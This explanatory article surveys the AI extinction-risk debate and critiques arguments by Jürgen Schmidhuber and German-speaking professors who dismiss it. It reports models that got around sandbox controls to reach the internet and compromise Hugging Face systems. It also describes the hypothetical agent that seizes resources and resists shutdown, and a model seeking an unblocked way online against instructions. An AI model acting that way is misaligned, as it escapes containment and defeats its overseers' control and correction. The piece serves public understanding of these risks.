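# Jürgen Schmidhuber and other German-speaking AI researchers who dismiss existential risk

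## The extinction warnings and the researchers who reject them

Since 2023 many prominent AI researchers, including the heads of companies that build the most capable systems, have warned that artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone. Several well-known German-speaking researchers have publicly replied that this fear is misplaced or overblown. The best known is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist from Munich who did early work on neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI. Schmidhuber expects superintelligence, machines far more capable than people, and sees no reason to fear it. Most of the German-speaking professors who reject the fear doubt that such machines are near and regard today's systems as tools without a will.

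### The terms of the dispute

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. *Existential risk* also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting loss of control to machines. People often confuse the two, which makes the numbers they quote unclear. AI researchers often share guesses at "p(doom)", the probability of disaster, but *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from Axios, explains that some of them mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. The 10 to 25 percent that Axios attributes to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is for a catastrophic outcome and should not be read as an estimate of extinction.

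*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do almost everything a human mind can. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. People who expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence usually expect this to happen through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the methods for building and training AI, and each improvement speeds up the next.

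*Alignment* means training and designing an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. An *AI agent* is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses tools, such as internet access, to carry out a task over many steps on its own. An *instrumental goal* is something, such as gaining access or resources, that a system pursues only because it helps with its assigned task.

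The usual argument for worry combines these ideas. Suppose a company gives an agent a demanding task. More computing power or access would help with almost any such task, and a shutdown would end it, so the agent may gather resources and resist shutdown even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. While the system is weak, people notice and correct it. Once it is much more capable than they are, correction may fail, and a badly aligned system could then pursue its aims unhindered. Human extinction is one possible result. Misuse, such as building a biological weapon with an obedient AI's help, is a separate worry because the user has not lost control of the AI. Critics of the loss-of-control argument reject different steps of it.

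### Spring 2023

Researchers had argued about all this for years, mostly among themselves. Within ten weeks in the spring of 2023 it became front-page news.

The warnings began on 22 March 2023 with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. It did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out that month. More than 1,100 technologists and researchers signed in March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds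 of signatories in open letter*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive. The count later passed 31,000. The letter does not use the word "extinction". It came closest when it asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped lay the groundwork for modern neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google, where he had worked since 2013. *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023), which draws on several interviews with him, reports that he wanted to talk about safety without having to consider Google's business. He had also changed his mind about the technology, and now thought such systems were very close to overtaking people in intelligence and would later leave them far behind. Part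 of his reasoning was that many copies of one network can learn separately and pool the results at once, as though 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. In his "nightmare scenario", a ruler gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and the robots arrive at getting more power, an instrumental goal in the sense above. Hinton has since put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, though Axios also quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

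The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, put the risk of extinction into the headlines with its *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

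Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who signed the statement, wrote two days later that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he had read the statement as ranking AI alongside future pandemics in the effort it deserves, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The list of names is therefore good evidence that eminent people wanted the subject taken seriously, but weaker evidence of how likely each of them thought extinction was.

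### September 2026

AI systems had changed a great deal by the time the debate returned in force. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that some of their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Hall (2026) recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that OpenAI's models, during a cybersecurity test, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. That July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology.

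On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon claimed that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they say so more openly in private than to the press. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not accuse them of faking it. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor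 to move faster if they stop.

Colleagues still at Anthropic agreed with him, which made the episode hard to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces. His estimate is for future systems. In a further remark, which NDTV carried, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

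Coxon repeated the warning when questioned before the New York City Council on 5 October. He said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). His estimate was for loss of control on the current path, and he gave no number for extinction. By then Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that development needed to slow down, while President Trump had dismissed the fears as a "hoax".

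The German news agency dpa reported the story the morning after the resignation, and the Ostfriesen-Zeitung ran the report as *Drastische Mahnungen* ("drastic warnings"). The Austrian agency APA covered the New York hearing in a report that News.at published as *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* ("AI expert renews warning of 'extinction of humanity'", 2026). Editors then looked for local experts to comment.

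The size of the audience is weak evidence of whether Coxon is right. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since American opinion had meanwhile turned against data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief, true or false, comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep running into it.

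### What it can mean to dismiss the risk

A researcher who dismisses the extinction warnings may be making any of four claims. Each needs different evidence, and a good reply to one often does not answer the others.

The boldest argument against the extinction warnings is that AI cannot wipe out humanity. Sepp Hochreiter, a professor of AI in Linz, Austria, comes close to this position in *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, an interview with Judex (2026). Asked about the fear of extinction, he answers that he does not see the danger at all. He says that AI is a technology like the car, that people kill people, and that an AI has no will of its own and does only what someone has taught it. If he is right about what kind of thing AI is, nobody needs to estimate the risk. But his view also has to be true of future systems, and it leaves open the problem of instrumental goals, which on the usual argument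 require only a task, not a will. Hochreiter does find other fears about AI justified, including the manipulation of elections and the monopoly of American and Chinese companies.

Some critics make the more modest claim that extinction is very unlikely. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted by Axios. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains that he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would manage to kill everyone. That is a fair demand, but it bears on extinction much more than on loss of control, which could be permanent with most of humanity still alive. "Very unlikely" also needs a number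 before anyone can act on it. A one percent chance of losing eight billion people is 80 million deaths in expectation, so a critic who wants to justify doing nothing must argue either that the probability is well below one percent or that nothing would help.

Others hold that the danger is too far off to matter now. Schneier quotes Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected in 2023 that most signers of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate. Someone can hold this view and still believe that superintelligence would be very dangerous when it came. The position depends on forecasts, and it weakens as the predicted date approaches. It also depends on how long precautions would take, because waiting is unsafe if the danger is twenty years away and the remedy takes twenty-five.

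The remaining claim is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and is happy for people to discuss it as such. But he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it is "very, very harmful" as the dominant discourse. Marcus goes further, arguing that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful because investors hear it as a promise. Even if all of this is true, the risk of extinction could still be real. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already answered the general point in 2023, when he said that governments and industry should address the immediate harms and also confront the threat to human existence.

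In practice people combine these. Marcus thinks extinction is very unlikely and talk of it is damaging, and Lazar and his co-writers said "a way off" and then turned directly to the harms they considered more urgent. People can also ask for calm without taking any of the four positions. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher whom Hall interviewed about the summer's break-ins, considers them security incidents that better security practice can help with. He declines to predict the future and readily says that alignment looks harder than his own work.

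### Schmidhuber and the German-speaking professors

Schmidhuber has been predicting since the 1970s that something smarter than himself could arrive within his lifetime, so he cannot dismiss the danger as too far off. He told The Nomad Magazine, in the article *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that many colleagues used to think it would take far longer, perhaps millennia, but that a lot of them have recently changed their views.

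He made his name at the Technical University of Munich around 1990 with work on recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and feed their previous state back in with each new input, which gives them a kind of memory. Early versions forgot quickly. During training, corrections pass back through every earlier step, and repeated multiplication usually shrinks them to almost nothing, so the network never learns that a word at the beginning matters at the end. Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student, analysed the problem in his 1991 thesis. To solve it, the two developed long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information forward in a cell that changes mainly by addition and uses small learned "gates" to control what enters and leaves it. Google adopted LSTM in 2015 and put it on billions of smartphones. Schmidhuber also traces image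 generators and the networks inside ChatGPT back to papers he published in 1990 and 1991, though other researchers dispute how direct the line is.

Schmidhuber has directed the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, in the Italian-speaking part of Switzerland, since 1995. In 2021 he also took charge of an AI research programme at KAUST, a Saudi university for science and technology.

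The other researchers mostly hold chairs at German and Austrian universities, and some work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit company with industrial firms among its shareholders. DFKI mainly does applied research in fields such as manufacturing, robotics and language technology, and its department heads are usually also university professors. Hochreiter has founded a start-up in Linz, NXAI, to build what he calls the brain for robots.

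## What Schmidhuber has said, and whether the argument holds

Schmidhuber has been answering questions about AI and human extinction since at least 2011, and his early answers weren't especially reassuring. That year a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, emailed questions to AI researchers and posted their replies. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber put the probability that badly made AI wipes people out at "Low for the next few months", an answer that is half a joke and doesn't cover later years. Asked next how likely an AI of about human level was to rewrite itself into something massively superhuman within hours or days, he replied "High for the next few decades". His main reason was that some of his own group's work seemed to be almost there.

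He had in mind the Gödel machine, a design for recursive self-improvement that he published in 2003. Its user supplies a utility function, which is a formula for scoring outcomes. One part of the program searches for a proof that some change to the code would raise the expected score, given the computing time available. When it finds one, the program makes the change, and it may rewrite the proof searcher too. Schmidhuber suggested starting with a search method by his colleague Marcus Hutter. For any well-defined problem, this method is almost as fast as the best provable algorithm, apart from a fixed delay that can be enormous. Schmidhuber called this delay the "ominous constant slowdown" and granted that it matters for many real problems. So the proof that the design is optimal in theory was weak evidence, in 2011, that rapid self-improvement was close.

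The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building AGI. Schmidhuber replied that attempts to allow only friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody posts a practical recipe, many users will plug in many different goals, some of them in conflict with human ones, and physics and the supply of resources will determine which AIs multiply. As for which values are good, he said, "The survivors will define this in hindsight". A reader commented that the obvious next step was not to publish such a recipe, and that Schmidhuber had missed this.

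### From the asteroid belt to Tokyo

Over the next few years, Schmidhuber gave more emphasis to space. At a WIRED conference in 2016, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and a galaxy colonised by AI a few million years later. (Futurism's headline, *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, conflates the two dates.) He said humans would play no big role in this, "but that's ok".

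In a June 2017 keynote at AI for Good, a United Nations summit, he cut his estimate of how long AIs would take to spread through the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years. The estimate assumes that AIs travel as radio signals, which requires receivers at their destinations. He told the audience, "We are not going to stay the crown of creation", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017).

Interviewers asked him whether people should be afraid. The Guardian profiled him that year under a headline about machines giving people as much attention as people give ants, and in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he explained why he finds the comparison comforting. He said most beings are mainly interested in their own kind, so superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He added that people are smarter than ants, but "you are not going to kill them",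 and there are still far more ants than people. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he was asked whether people could die out as the Neanderthals did. He said no, but he conceded that humans are "responsible for the accidental extermination of a lot of species" and didn't explain why the same couldn't happen to us.

By 2023 he was replying to open letters. He spoke to The Guardian in May, and on 15 June, sixteen days after the extinction statement, he recorded an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. He said that some of the people writing the letters "are just seeking attention". He also said that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever", and according to the programme's notes, he supports alignment research but doubts that anyone can fully control the goals of advanced systems. In *The Father of Generative AI Without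 Turing Award*, a 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear, he limited his reassurance to the present, saying that "currently, AI does not pose new existential threats".

Schmidhuber has said little new about extinction since then. The podcast released another conversation in January 2025, but it was filmed earlier, and getAbstract's summary of the episode includes his usual comparison with hydrogen bombs and his usual account of AI leaving for space. In September 2026, when much of the industry was talking about recursive self-improvement, he published a history of the idea that begins with his own 1987 thesis. On 24 September, sixteen days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest at the race to self-improving superintelligence, Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced that Schmidhuber was joining the Tokyo company as Chief Scientific Advisor and would help guide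 its new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. Neither the announcement nor the abstract of his history mentions any danger to people.

For fifteen years Schmidhuber has made nearly the same forecast, that AI will overtake people within decades, set its own goals and leave Earth. When Jazzyear asked him in 2024 what was new in his thinking about AGI, he said the only difference was that more people were listening.

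His account of how AI will stay friendly has changed much more. In 2011 he predicted that users would give AIs all sorts of goals and the fittest would win. By 2023 he was saying that commercial pressure steered the technology towards what is good for people, and in 2024 he recommended educating AIs as we do children.

Schmidhuber may also have changed his mind about the speed of takeoff. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that self-improvement in software has become practical, but that the full kind will need self-improving hardware in the physical world. Rebuilding mines and chip factories takes much longer than hours or days, so if he is right, the jump he thought likely in 2011 would too.

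### The arguments for staying calm

Schmidhuber told The Guardian that a pause wouldn't work, because it would need every country capable of building advanced AI to take part, and some would refuse because countries have different goals. The premises are plausible, and the 2023 letter contained no answer to them. But the argument is only about whether a pause would work, and a danger that nobody can stop is still a danger, arguably a worse one. The argument is also odd coming from someone who so often brings up the hydrogen bomb, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting its testing and numbers despite trusting each other very little.

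Schmidhuber is optimistic because he thinks companies build what people will pay for, and people pay for AI that makes their lives longer, healthier and easier. As a result, he told MLST, "there is a tremendous bias towards good AI". Tests can examine whether sales pressure produces well-behaved systems, but his own forecasts weaken the argument. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk in Spain, Schmidhuber (2024) distinguished AIs that serve as human tools from AIs that set their own goals, and said that the tools will never become as smart as the others. Customers choose among tools, but it is hard to see how they would influence AIs that set their own goals. He also expects "enormous commercial pressure" to build machines that can mine materials, repair themselves and copy themselves, because the owners will become very rich. The market would therefore reward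 self-copying factories as well as helpful assistants, and people might not be able to switch the factories off.

Schmidhuber argues that the tools available to criminals and terrorists are available to everybody else too, so defenders can use good AI against bad. This works where attack and defence are about equally hard, as they may be in parts of computer security. It works less well for a new disease, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defenders have to make a vaccine and deliver it to billions. The argument is also only an answer to misuse. Schmidhuber takes for granted that the defenders' AI does what they want, which is what people who worry about loss of control dispute.

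Schmidhuber's favourite argument, which he has used for decades, compares AI with the hydrogen bomb. He says we should fear existing bombs more, because they could destroy civilisation without help from AI, and today's AI can do nothing comparable. He told MLST that he worried more about a weapon already six decades old that could end civilisation in two hours. This was a reasonable ranking of present dangers in 2023, though destroying civilisation is not the same as killing everyone. But it doesn't show how the dangers will rank in 2045, and Schmidhuber has little basis for assuming that the ranking will hold, because he expects AI to be smarter than people by then, while the bomb will be much the same. We also don't have to choose between the two dangers, since they add up, and an AI that got into military systems could increase the danger from the bombs.

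Schmidhuber also rejects the idea of a single all-powerful machine. According to getAbstract's summary, he expects many AIs that compete and collaborate, each with its own objectives. The argument is that if no AI dominates, none can impose its aims on the world. One of the LessWrong commenters raised a problem with this in 2011. If an AI can go from human level to vastly superhuman in days, the first to do it may be so far ahead that no rival can check it. A slower climb, which Schmidhuber's remarks on hardware suggest, would make a balance more likely. But that balance would protect the AIs from one another, not necessarily humans. European powers checked one another for centuries, which did very little for the people whose land they were competing over. For humans to benefit, at least some of the strong AIs would have to act in their interests, which requires alignment.

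Schmidhuber's comparison with children is worth considering because it addresses alignment directly. When Jazzyear suggested to him that AGI leaves no room for trial and error, he replied that one might as well stop having babies, since any baby could become a serial killer; we educate them, and that greatly improves the odds. He had earlier told The Hindu that nobody can prove that a child will always do the right thing, particularly one smarter than its parents, and that artificial networks are at least easier to inspect after something goes wrong. These points are true, but society survives serial killers because each is one person, no stronger than the people around them. A badly raised AI could exist in a million copies and be more capable than everyone trying to stop it, and inspecting it afterwards would help only if people survived to do so.

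Some of the letter-writers probably do want attention. On the other side, someone who advises a laboratory for recursive self-improvement has an interest in people not being frightened of it, but neither motive has any bearing on who is right.

### How much sunlight there is, and where one has to start

Schmidhuber's most distinctive argument is that AIs will leave us alone because they will move into space. Nearly all the energy and matter that a growing AI civilisation could use lies away from Earth, so he says AIs with their own goals will go where the resources are. He adds that beings fight those who want the same things, and that AIs living among the asteroids won't want what people want.

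The first premise is easy to check. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to Earth it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share that Earth catches is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / (4*d*²)

With *R* = 6,371 km and *d* = 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that there is a billion times more sunlight in space than here, which understates the ratio by a factor of about two.

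But no civilisation needs a whole star's energy at first. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, counting every kind of fuel. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times as much. If an industry of today's size kept doubling its consumption, it would take 13 doublings to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another 31 to match the Sun's total output. Earth receives a tiny share of that output, but it is enough for the first 13 doublings, when somebody still has to make the rockets and the first robot factories from metal mined on Earth. Schmidhuber doesn't dispute that the expansion would start here. In the talk in Spain, he described AIs spreading "from the biosphere, throughout the solar system".

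People would be in trouble well before the thirteenth doubling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has argued for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, points to waste heat. If fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, he said in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". A rough calculation supports him. Earth absorbs around 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and has to radiate the same amount back into space. After a little over nine doublings, humanity would use about 600 times as much energy as it does now, and fusion would add a tenth to the heat Earth has to radiate. Because the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, Earth's radiating temperature of 255 kelvin would rise by about 2.4 percent, or some 6°C, before any knock-on effects.

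Schmidhuber could answer that the machines needn't wait so long. A self-copying factory can start from one small seed, and a few rockets might carry enough seeds to the asteroid belt to make Earth's resources uninteresting early on. That may be true for some AIs, but he predicts many with different goals. Those that stayed to use nearby resources would get a head start, which matters because, by his own 2011 account, the AIs that multiply fastest will inherit the future.

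### Ants, frogs and indifference

This is a particular case of the main objection to Schmidhuber. He reassures us that superintelligent AI won't hate us, but hardly any of the people he is arguing with say that it will. An indifferent AI would be just as deadly as a hostile one if it were strong enough and wanted the land we live on. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, described this worry on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

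The ant example fits this objection rather well, since a builder who pours concrete over a nest has nothing against ants. Ants as a whole survive because they are tiny, breed fast and can live in places we have no use for. People are large, reproduce slowly, and need farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. Frogs, which Schmidhuber also likes to mention, are a poor example for his argument because the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists about two in five amphibian species as threatened, and habitat loss is the most common cause.

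Schmidhuber could best reply by using the sunlight figure differently. If Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, an AI civilisation would give up almost nothing by sparing it. For someone who earns €100,000 a year, the same share would be less than a hundredth of a cent. Even the faintest preference for keeping people around would therefore be enough. He thinks the AIs will have a much stronger one, because life and civilisation are the most interesting things within reach and the AIs will want to understand their own origins.

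This is a serious reply, and it makes extinction look less inevitable than Soares and Yudkowsky think. One of its two weak points is timing. A civilisation that already has the Sun would give up little by sparing Earth, but one that is just starting would give up a lot.

The other is curiosity. Schmidhuber has spent decades building it into machines, so we know fairly exactly what he means by it. In his 1990 design, one neural network acts and a second tries to predict the results. The first is rewarded when the second is wrong, which pushes it to try things whose outcome isn't yet known. As the predictor learns, familiar situations stop producing reward and the system moves on. A machine with this kind of curiosity would find people fascinating until it could predict them. Schmidhuber more or less says so. He told The Hindu that AIs will be very interested in us "as long as they don't understand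 life and civilisation", and in the long run much more interested in each other. Even while it lasts, their interest wouldn't necessarily protect us, since biologists are very interested in mice and still kill them in experiments.

He could still be right about what the AIs will do. But his argument requires nearly all of them to behave this way throughout the stage when Earth matters most to them, and he offers no mechanism that would make them do so.

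### "But that's ok"

Schmidhuber largely dismisses the risk of human extinction, but he predicts a lasting loss of control to machines, which is also an existential risk. He told The Hindu that extinction won't happen, though he has since allowed that nobody can prove we're safe. In the Geneva keynote, he predicted that AIs would choose their own goals and that people would be unable to follow their expansion. In remarks from the Spanish event, collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he looks back from the far future at a moment when "the tools weren't tools any longer", after which almost all intelligence was AI. The Nomad Magazine headlined Andrian Kreye's interview with him *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*.

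On a milder reading, people might keep the Earth, live long and healthy lives on it, and merely miss out on the galaxy. Schmidhuber does expect the near future to revolve around humans. But people would keep the Earth only because far more powerful beings let them, and they would have no recourse if those beings changed their minds. Most of those who signed warnings in 2023 would count that as a disaster, or at least as a terrible gamble.

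Schmidhuber considers it a privilege to witness the rise of machines cleverer than humans. He told the Geneva audience that we can "feel beauty in being part of this grander process", and compared it to the origin of life. This is a value judgement, so no forecast can refute it. Someone who thinks intelligence and discovery are what matter, regardless of who does the discovering, can agree with him without contradiction. He also believes machines can be conscious, and says some in his laboratory already are. This helps his case, because a galaxy full of unconscious machines would give much less reason for pride. But most people care about particular people and their children, and the existence of something cleverer doesn't answer that concern.

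He also gives them little reason to change their minds. He said in Geneva that "the universe wants to make its next step towards high complexity", but a universe doesn't want anything, and if it did, we wouldn't be obliged to go along. He was more candid in 2011, when he said that the survivors will decide what was good, and that makes his later remarks less comforting. By that standard, a future in which AI had killed everyone would also count as fine, since nobody would be left to disagree.

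## What German AI professors have told the press

Unlike Schmidhuber, the German professors who reject the fear of extinction have told journalists for more than ten years that superintelligence is a long way off, or that a machine cannot want anything. The forecast now looks much less plausible, but whether a machine can want anything is still worth debating.

### A long way off

In 2015 Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of DFKI, told an interviewer that it was science fiction to claim AI could become independent and threaten humanity. He said more than thirty years of work in the field had only increased his respect for human intelligence. Programs already beat people at backgammon and at finding regularities in huge amounts of data, he said, but they had less everyday common sense than a preschool child, and no system could teach a child to ride a bicycle. He blamed popular writers such as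 the American futurist Ray Kurzweil for inflating expectations. He also said that the fears deserved to be taken seriously, and that attacks on AI systems, programming errors and criminal misuse were real risks.

Wahlster described the AI of 2015 fairly, but he drew a conclusion about AI in general. He also counted on self-learning systems being made to explain their advice, and said that operators in a nuclear power station shouldn't carry out a recommendation they couldn't understand. That safeguard works when a system only gives advice, but it has weakened since then because AI agents carry out the next step themselves, often with nobody monitoring them.

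Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, thought AGI would take a long time and did not expect to see it in his lifetime. He was one of four guests at a briefing on 1 December 2023, recorded in *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) ("Is AI on the way to superintelligence?") by Science Media Center Germany, a non-profit that puts researchers in touch with journalists. Kersting said too much was missing, including a feel for objects and a grasp of social norms. He said ChatGPT couldn't bake a pizza, and that teaching a machine to do so is harder than it sounds. ChatGPT had turned one the day before, and he said it still couldn't blow out a birthday candle.

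Kersting sets the bar for AGI very high. The moderator asked whether an AI with no dexterity might still be superior to us in many intellectual fields, which is the possibility that worries people. Kersting replied that if AGI means a system that solves every task anyone can think of, it cannot exist, because logic contains truths that nobody can prove. This argument rules out an all-knowing machine, but a machine can be dangerous without knowing everything.

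Marcus Liwicki, who works at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, disputed Schmidhuber's forecast of superintelligence by around 2040, saying that the assumptions behind such forecasts had already proved false. He mainly cited the price of data storage and the energy that larger models would need. These obstacles could delay superintelligence but don't rule it out.

Jessica Heesen, a philosopher of technology in Tübingen, described a well-known scenario in which someone asks an AI for a lung cancer remedy and it starts killing everyone, since without people there is no lung cancer. She called this completely unrealistic and science fiction. She accepted that systems with some autonomy can get out of control, but treated that as a question of product safety.

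Heesen is right that this story doesn't describe today's language models well, since they can explain why killing the patients isn't a cure. But a system can correctly represent what people mean and still not act on it. In 2026, Jonas Geiping, a safety researcher in Tübingen, gave the more modest example of a model that is told to solve a task without going online but looks for a way online that nobody has technically blocked. This can happen without any misunderstanding if training rewards solving the task more reliably than it rewards following the instruction.

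### Far off, but not harmless

Holger Hoos, the fourth guest in 2023, shows why a forecast that AGI is distant shouldn't count as a dismissal of its risks. Hoos, who holds a Humboldt professorship in Aachen, agreed with Kersting that AGI was far away, but said that research aiming to create it "should be banned, full stop". He saw no technical reason why progress would stop at the human level. If it went further, he would worry a great deal about loss of control, because intelligence can defeat many safeguards.

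Hoos compared the risk from AGI to asteroids, which he said people should take seriously before they find one that will hit in three years. Kersting answered that we don't discuss asteroids as though they mattered as much as climate change, and that the open letters had given AGI that prominence. He was afraid that this distracted people from current problems. Hoos largely agreed. He thought some researchers should work on the risks of AGI, as some people at NASA work on asteroids, but that the subject shouldn't dominate public debate. Kersting thought German law already rules out building AGI, because it forbids cloning and he saw no difference between a biological clone and a silicon one. The two had similar forecasts and priorities, and neither wanted anyone to build AGI. Hoos's reason was the danger, which Kersting preferred people not discuss while there were current problems to solve.

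In March 2025 Saarland University (2025) advertised an interview with Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, by the broadcaster BR24. According to the notice, he answered "no" to a question it doesn't give, and said that AI has great potential to create value, including in Europe. Nothing in the notice concerns extinction, so it doesn't show that Krüger dismisses existential risk. DFKI's essay *Die Herausforderung der KI liegt jenseits der Singularität* ("The challenge of AI lies beyond the singularity") argues that building ever more powerful models isn't enough, and that human control needs regulation as well as technology.

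In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5, Hoos spoke again at a Science Media Center Germany briefing, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* ("Are language models a path to artificial general intelligence?"). He still considered AGI very far off. He said language models were bad at strict logical reasoning, and he saw no way for scaling or gradual improvement to fix that. If AGI were available the day after tomorrow, he said, it would be a catastrophe for society and the economy, to put it mildly.

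Michael Franke, a linguist in Tübingen who studies language models and human thought, found nothing in GPT-5 that brought AGI closer. He used chess to compare how models and people learn. A small language model trained only on lists of moves can pick up the positions and the rules. But if someone invents a new piece, a human player needs two or three examples of how it moves, while the model needs almost complete retraining. Franke still called himself enthusiastic about the technology and didn't rule out astonishing new abilities.

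Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI ethics in Stuttgart, was more cautious about predicting limits. He said learning from a few examples was one of the abilities that had appeared unexpectedly as models grew, so he wasn't sure that Franke's new piece would defeat a large model. He expected machine-written code to become clearly better than human code if the trend continued. He warned against listing what AI cannot do today, because it may be able to do those things two years later. He called alignment a fairly successful technical enterprise so far, but considered research on aligning a superintelligence very speculative. He said it was an open question how alignment would work after a sudden explosion of intelligence.

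Hagendorff's warning has held up better than Hoos's forecast. A year later, Geiping told journalists that within two years models had gone from being unable to do mathematics to understanding it really well at university level. He credited reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. That is a change of method as well as scale, so Hoos was right that something new was needed, but it arrived much faster than he suggested, and inside language models.

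### The briefing of 25 August 2026

By the summer of 2026 the question was also about the present, since AI companies had just disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments. Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026) ("Large language models") records what three researchers told journalists two weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation. The transcript is machine-made and unedited, and it gets Geiping's name wrong, so it is safer to rely on the speakers' arguments than on their exact words.

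Kersting, who spoke first, acknowledged that language models can do serious damage. He said that the ability that helps people program also helps them write malware, and that systems that act over many steps without human involvement are more likely to do something nobody foresaw. He wanted neither euphoria nor alarm. He said the phrase "breaking out" humanises the systems, which may not know they are locked in, and that in many of the cases the developers had greatly reduced the safeguards.

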